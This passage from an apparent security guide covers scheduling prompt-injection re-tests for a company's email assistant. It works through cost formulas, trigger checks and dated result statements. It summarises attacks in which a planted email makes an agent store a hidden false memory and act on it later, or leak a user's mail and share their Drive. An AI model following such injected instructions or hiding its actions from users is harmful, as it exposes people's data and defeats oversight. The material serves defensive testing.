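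The run therefore leads to one targeted check, which costs $500. A full re-test after each disclosure would have cost the company $32,000 in ten days, as much as it spends on quarterly tests in a year.

The email attack deserves the check even though the invented assistant keeps no memory between conversations. A meeting that the assistant creates today and reads next week could act as memory, and an attacker could use the same kind of email to get mail forwarded. The Next Web doesn't name the paper, but its account resembles the work of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They assumed an attacker who can send one email and gets no feedback. They trained a model to write that email by testing it against their own imitation of a personal agent. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of it,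 and acted on it in a later session.

When the agent checked mail unattended, the trained attacker succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five kinds of hand-written attack never succeeded on either model. An automated search that made up to 50 revisions per case succeeded in 40% of a smaller set of 20 cases on GPT-5.4, but in none on Sonnet 4.6. A tester who spends half a day rewording emails could easily miss a weakness that the trained attacker would find, so the company should expect targeted checks to catch only some relevant attacks.

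*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), another July paper, also covers memory poisoning, using an assistant that manages office email and calendars as its example. Since the attack class is the same, the company should add the paper to the check already under way rather than start a second one.

The fourth study matters mainly for the change alarm. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of 2,517 connectors changed within about six weeks, and that 21 that could previously only read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it. The nine minutes in the title is the average time between changes across all the connectors combined. If the email assistant used two typical connectors that changed independently, the chance of at least one changing in six weeks would be about 60%. A company that uses suppliers' connectors without fixing their versions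 may never have a system that stays unchanged for a whole quarter. PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes, but its counts are specific enough for others to check.

Clusters like this arise partly by chance. If 24 attacks worth checking appeared each year, independently of one another, any given ten-day period would have about a 0.5% chance of containing four or more. A year has 36 such periods, so this would happen in roughly one year in six. Researchers also publish in bursts. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how Johann Rehberger published a report every day in the first half of August 2025, covering prompt injection in tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. In August 2026, two weeks after The Next Web's article, the security company Zenity presented another set of attacks on AI browsers at the Black Hat conference.

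A fixed calendar works badly when disclosures come in clusters. If a company finished its quarterly re-test just before the July disclosures, it wouldn't test again until October. Scheduling the October test earlier would help only until the next cluster.

### Whether triggers pay

Targeted checks cost money, but they can also justify a longer interval between full re-tests. Suppose the triggers catch a share q of relevant attacks, w years after each becomes known, and the checks cost k a year. The full re-tests find the rest. With c, r, L and T as before, this gives

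yearly cost = c/T + (1 − q)rLT/2 + qrLw + k

and the best interval is √(2c/((1 − q)rL)). In the running example, 24 checks a year at $500 cost $12,000, and the company responds within a week. All the figures are invented.

| Share of relevant attacks caught by triggers | Best interval between full re-tests | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| No triggers | 3.1 months | $62,000 |
| 30% | 3.7 months | $65,000 |
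| 50% | 4.4 months | $58,000 |
| 75% | 6.2 months | $46,000 |

When the triggers catch half of the attacks, the company spends about $22,000 on full re-tests and $12,000 on checks, and loses $22,000 to attacks the triggers miss. The attacks the triggers catch cost another $2,300 during the week before the company responds.

Triggers save money only if they catch more than about 40% of relevant attacks. Even if they catch half, taking about two and a half weeks to respond would use up nearly all of the saving. A rise in the number of checks could do the same, which makes good screening valuable. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit* cites a 540% increase in valid prompt injection reports to bug bounty platforms in 2025. If the company had to make 48 checks a year to catch the same one attack, its yearly cost would be $70,000, more than with no triggers.

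Most of the benefit comes from the longer interval. A company whose certificate requires quarterly tests can't lengthen the interval, and would save only about $700 a year by adding triggers that catch half of the attacks. Triggers would still make its losses depend less on when attacks appear.

The company doesn't know in advance what share the triggers will catch. If they catch nothing, moving from a three-month interval to 4.4 months raises the annual cost from $74,000 to $78,000. If they catch half, the move saves about $3,000. Because the possible gain and loss are so similar, the company has little reason to hurry and should keep the three-month interval until it has measured the share.

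### One year of the schedule

The email assistant's first year might go as follows. The July disclosures are real, but everything that happens to the assistant is invented.

| Date | What happens | Next full re-test |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | Baseline test | 13 April |
| January to April | Six targeted checks find nothing, and no alarm goes off | 13 April |
| 13 April | Full re-test finds no new working attack | 13 July |
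| 13 July | Full re-test finds no new working attack | 12 October |
| 20 July | The employee reads about the email attack and starts a check | 12 October |
| 24 July | The attack works in 9 of 40 scenarios, and an engineer stops the assistant sending mail outside the company | 12 October |
| 7 August | The engineer finishes a repair | 12 October |
| 10 August | Full re-test of the repaired assistant finds no new working attack | 9 November |
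| 9 November | Full re-test finds an attack published on 14 September, and the engineer blocks the affected feature | Set after the repair |
| 14 December | Full re-test of the second repair finds no new working attack | 15 March 2027 |

The first quarter's tests cost $11,000 and find nothing. That alone is not enough reason for a manager to cancel the next test, because if the estimated rate of two relevant attacks a year is right, 61% of quarters will have none.

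The check on 24 July finds the attack eleven days after a full re-test found none. Without a trigger, the company would probably have learned of it on 12 October, after another 80 days and about $26,000 in losses, enough to pay for the year's checks twice.

The engineer repairs the assistant by adding ordinary code that holds every message to an outside address until the user approves it. This changes the assistant's permissions, so the January result no longer describes the system. The company runs a full re-test, records a new reference round for its weekly comparisons, and schedules the next full re-test for three months after 10 August. The targeted check alone wouldn't have moved that date, because it covered only one technique.

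The September attack doesn't trigger a re-test because the employee dismisses it as a rewording. It costs the company about $18,000 before the November re-test finds it. Over the year, the company pays $40,000 for five re-tests and $12,000 for checks, and loses about $20,000 to the two attacks. The $72,000 total is higher than the $61,000 the formula gives for quarterly re-tests with these triggers. Most of the difference is the cost of one extra re-test, because the formula leaves out tests that follow repairs.

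The triggers caught one of the year's two relevant attacks, but two attacks are too few to estimate what share the triggers catch in general. The company could learn more by collecting ten older attacks that work on a private copy of the assistant with its protections removed. A colleague would mix the papers describing these attacks into the weekly reading without telling the employee which ones they are. If the employee selects eight of them and six of those work in the targeted checks, the triggers catch roughly 60% of such attacks. The share for the real assistant is probably lower.

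### What to do with each result

A result is clean if no new attack works and the stored attacks succeed about as often as before. After a clean result, the company should add the new attacks it tried to the stored set, issue a dated statement, and book the next test. It shouldn't lengthen the interval much, because one clean quarter lowers the estimate only from two new working attacks a year to 1.7, which lengthens the best interval by about a week.

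If a new attack works, the company should first reproduce it and block the affected feature. It can then search its logs for signs that anyone has already used the attack, going back at least to the date the attack became public. That date also shows whether the attack appeared after the baseline test or the test missed it. If the test missed it, the company should lower its estimate of the detection probability.

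After a repair, testers should try the original attack and several rewordings of it, then confirm that the assistant still handles ordinary requests. If the repair changes any of the parts that have to stay unchanged, they should run a full re-test. If the company can't repair the weakness, it should leave the feature blocked or reduce what the assistant can do with it.

An attack that used to fail and now works needs more investigation, because an unchanged system shouldn't become weaker against the same email. Chance is the most likely explanation for a single success. If an email always has a 10% chance of working, there is about a 24% chance that it will fail all five attempts in January and then work at least once in five attempts in July. The tester should repeat the email at least 40 times, using the test software and system prompt date from January. If a language model judged the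 result, the tester should also rescore January's transcripts with the current judge.

If the higher rate persists, the company should treat it as a change alarm and compare the live configuration with the saved one. If the configuration has changed, the baseline result no longer applies. If it hasn't, the attack probably worked in January too and the testers missed it by chance. The attack doesn't count as a new arrival in either case, but the company still has to block it because it works.

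### A dated result statement

Managers, customers and auditors will often see only a summary of the test, and "passed" suggests a lasting property of the assistant. Product certification has long had this problem. Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020) pointed out that the Common Criteria certificates then in use showed that a product met its requirements on the date of certification, but did not guarantee that it would meet them later.

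The company can avoid giving the wrong impression by stating the result's dates and limits. Here is an invented example of a statement it could make after the 10 August re-test.

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| System version | Assistant release 14, with the model's full dated name and a checksum of the saved configuration |
| Attack cut-date | Attacks published up to 31 July 2026 |
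| Effort | 20 attacks run five times in 40 scenarios, an automated search with up to 150 attempts per scenario, and 20 hours of manual attacks, all by email or calendar invitation |
| Result | No new attack worked, and none of the 200 stored emails got mail sent outside the company without the user's approval (14 did in January) |
| Next full re-test | 9 November 2026 |
| Events that void the result earlier | A change to the model, system prompt, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, filters or settings, a confirmed incident, a new attack that works, or use by a new department |

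The attack cut-date, which is the publication date of the newest attack the testers considered, matters more than the date on the report. If testers stop collecting attacks on 31 July and the report appears on 15 September, the result is already six weeks old. The company should keep cut-dates about as far apart as its chosen test interval, because it learns little from an on-time test that uses last quarter's attacks.

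The statement should include the testing effort, because a clean result from two hours of testing means much less than one from 50 hours. It should also name any weakness the company has decided to accept. Otherwise, a customer who reads that no new attack worked could conclude that the system resists all attacks.

After a re-test, the company can update the previous statement instead of starting again. Under the EU's certification rules, as reproduced by Lexaris, evaluators who re-assess an unchanged product likewise add the new results to the previous technical report. The AI Security Institute wants developers to combine their evidence with their plan for reassessment and judge whether both together are sufficient, so a result with no next test date would not meet that standard.

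### When more testing is the wrong purchase

Re-testing helps a company discover an attack sooner, but it does nothing about an attack that the company already knows about and can't stop. For example, Manifold reported the imitated-click flaw in Claude for Chrome on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged it the next day (The Hacker News, 2026). The Hacker News examined the extension's current version itself and found the flaw still there, with no patch available as of 14 July. A customer who tested the extension every week during those 54 days could have found the same flaw seven times, but turning off the mode in which Claude acts without asking would have done more good.

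The same applies if attacks arrive faster than the company can repair the flaws they exploit. In an invented example, the only available engineer needs two months for each repair, so the company can complete six a year. If eight relevant attacks arrive each year, the backlog grows by two a year, and monthly tests would only add attacks to it sooner. The company needs another engineer or an LLM assistant with fewer powers.

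The company shouldn't wait for a complete fix. In a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025, David C says developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection fully. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Programmers can correct this flaw in conventional software, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model. According to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*, the prevailing view among security researchers is that prompt injection can't be prevented.

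This argument depends on how current models work, so it might not apply to a future design. But the company has to protect the model it has pinned, and it can do that with limits in ordinary code, which work even when the model follows injected instructions.

Such limits also reduce the need for tests. Suppose the approval step for outside mail cuts the loss from each undiscovered attack from $10,000 to $2,500 a month. The best interval doubles to 6.2 months, and the yearly cost of tests and late discovery falls from $62,000 to $31,000. If staff approve 100 messages a day at ten seconds each, the approvals take about 70 hours a year, or $7,000 of staff time, which leaves the company $24,000 better off. Halving the price of a re-test instead would save only $18,000. All these figures are invented, but they show how a restriction can save more than a cheaper test.

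Human approval also has limits. Manifold rated the severity of the flaw in Claude for Chrome at 7.7 out of 10 when the user has to approve the task, and 9.6 when Claude acts without asking. It also found a second weakness that could remove the approval step if combined with some future bug. Notebookcheck reports that in a Zenity demonstration, one prepared email, followed by an ordinary request to summarise the inbox, led Claude in Chrome to leak the user's Gmail contents and share their Google Drive with the attacker. The attack worked even in the mode that asks before acting. Callahan, at the news site Forkast, reports that some vendors declined to patch the flaws Zenity found in their products.

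The company should therefore enforce approval in code that the model can't influence, and show the user the real recipient and full message instead of the model's description of them. It should also ask for approval only when an action could do serious harm, because people who approve a hundred harmless requests a day will soon stop reading them.

Zhang and colleagues tested a cheaper safeguard, in which the user asks the agent to report what it checked and did. With an agent built on GPT-5.4, the share of attacks that met all three conditions for success fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. With Sonnet 4.6, it fell only from 48.2% to 23.2%. The request mostly exposed attacks rather than preventing them, since the GPT-5.4 agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases. Exposing an attack is still useful because a user who notices it can report it long before the next re-test. But this safeguard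 shouldn't be the only one, because it depends on the model to report its own actions accurately.

Restricting unattended work may also help. On all six models in the study, attacks succeeded more often when the agent checked mail in the background than when a user asked it to. The invented company could let its assistant sort mail overnight but send messages only while a user is present.

### Common failures and their signs

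Regular testing can find very little if testers only replay stored attacks. NVISO, a security company, describes a team that tested its chatbot against known jailbreaks and launched it with apparently good coverage. Two days later, a user got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt with a variation that the automated tests had never included. NVISO doesn't identify the team, so nobody can check the story.

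Closing a report can also create a false sense of progress. Anthropic closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the problem under an earlier one. Anthropic's internal report of that problem was marked resolved before 9 June, yet Manifold found the same code in the version it checked on 7 July. A company should close its own findings only after someone has rerun the attack and seen it fail.

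| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Testers only replay stored attacks | The success rate barely moves, and the report lists no attack published since the last test |
| Nobody is watching for new attacks | A whole quarter passes without a targeted check |
| Targeted checks keep postponing the full re-test | The next test date moves, but the last full re-test is older than the chosen interval |
| A repair blocks particular wording | The original attack fails, but a rewording works |
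| Tests outpace repairs | The same weakness appears in two successive reports |
| The "unchanged" system has changed | Connector versions or tool descriptions differ from the saved configuration |
| The loss estimate is out of date | Nobody has revised it since a new department began using the assistant |

A quarter without checks probably means that the employee has stopped screening or has started rejecting almost everything. If checks average six a quarter, a quarter with none would happen by chance only about once in 400 quarters.

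David C warns against repairs that block particular wording, since an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. Such repairs are tempting because they are quick and make the failed test pass. He also advises buyers to be suspicious of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their products reduce the risk.
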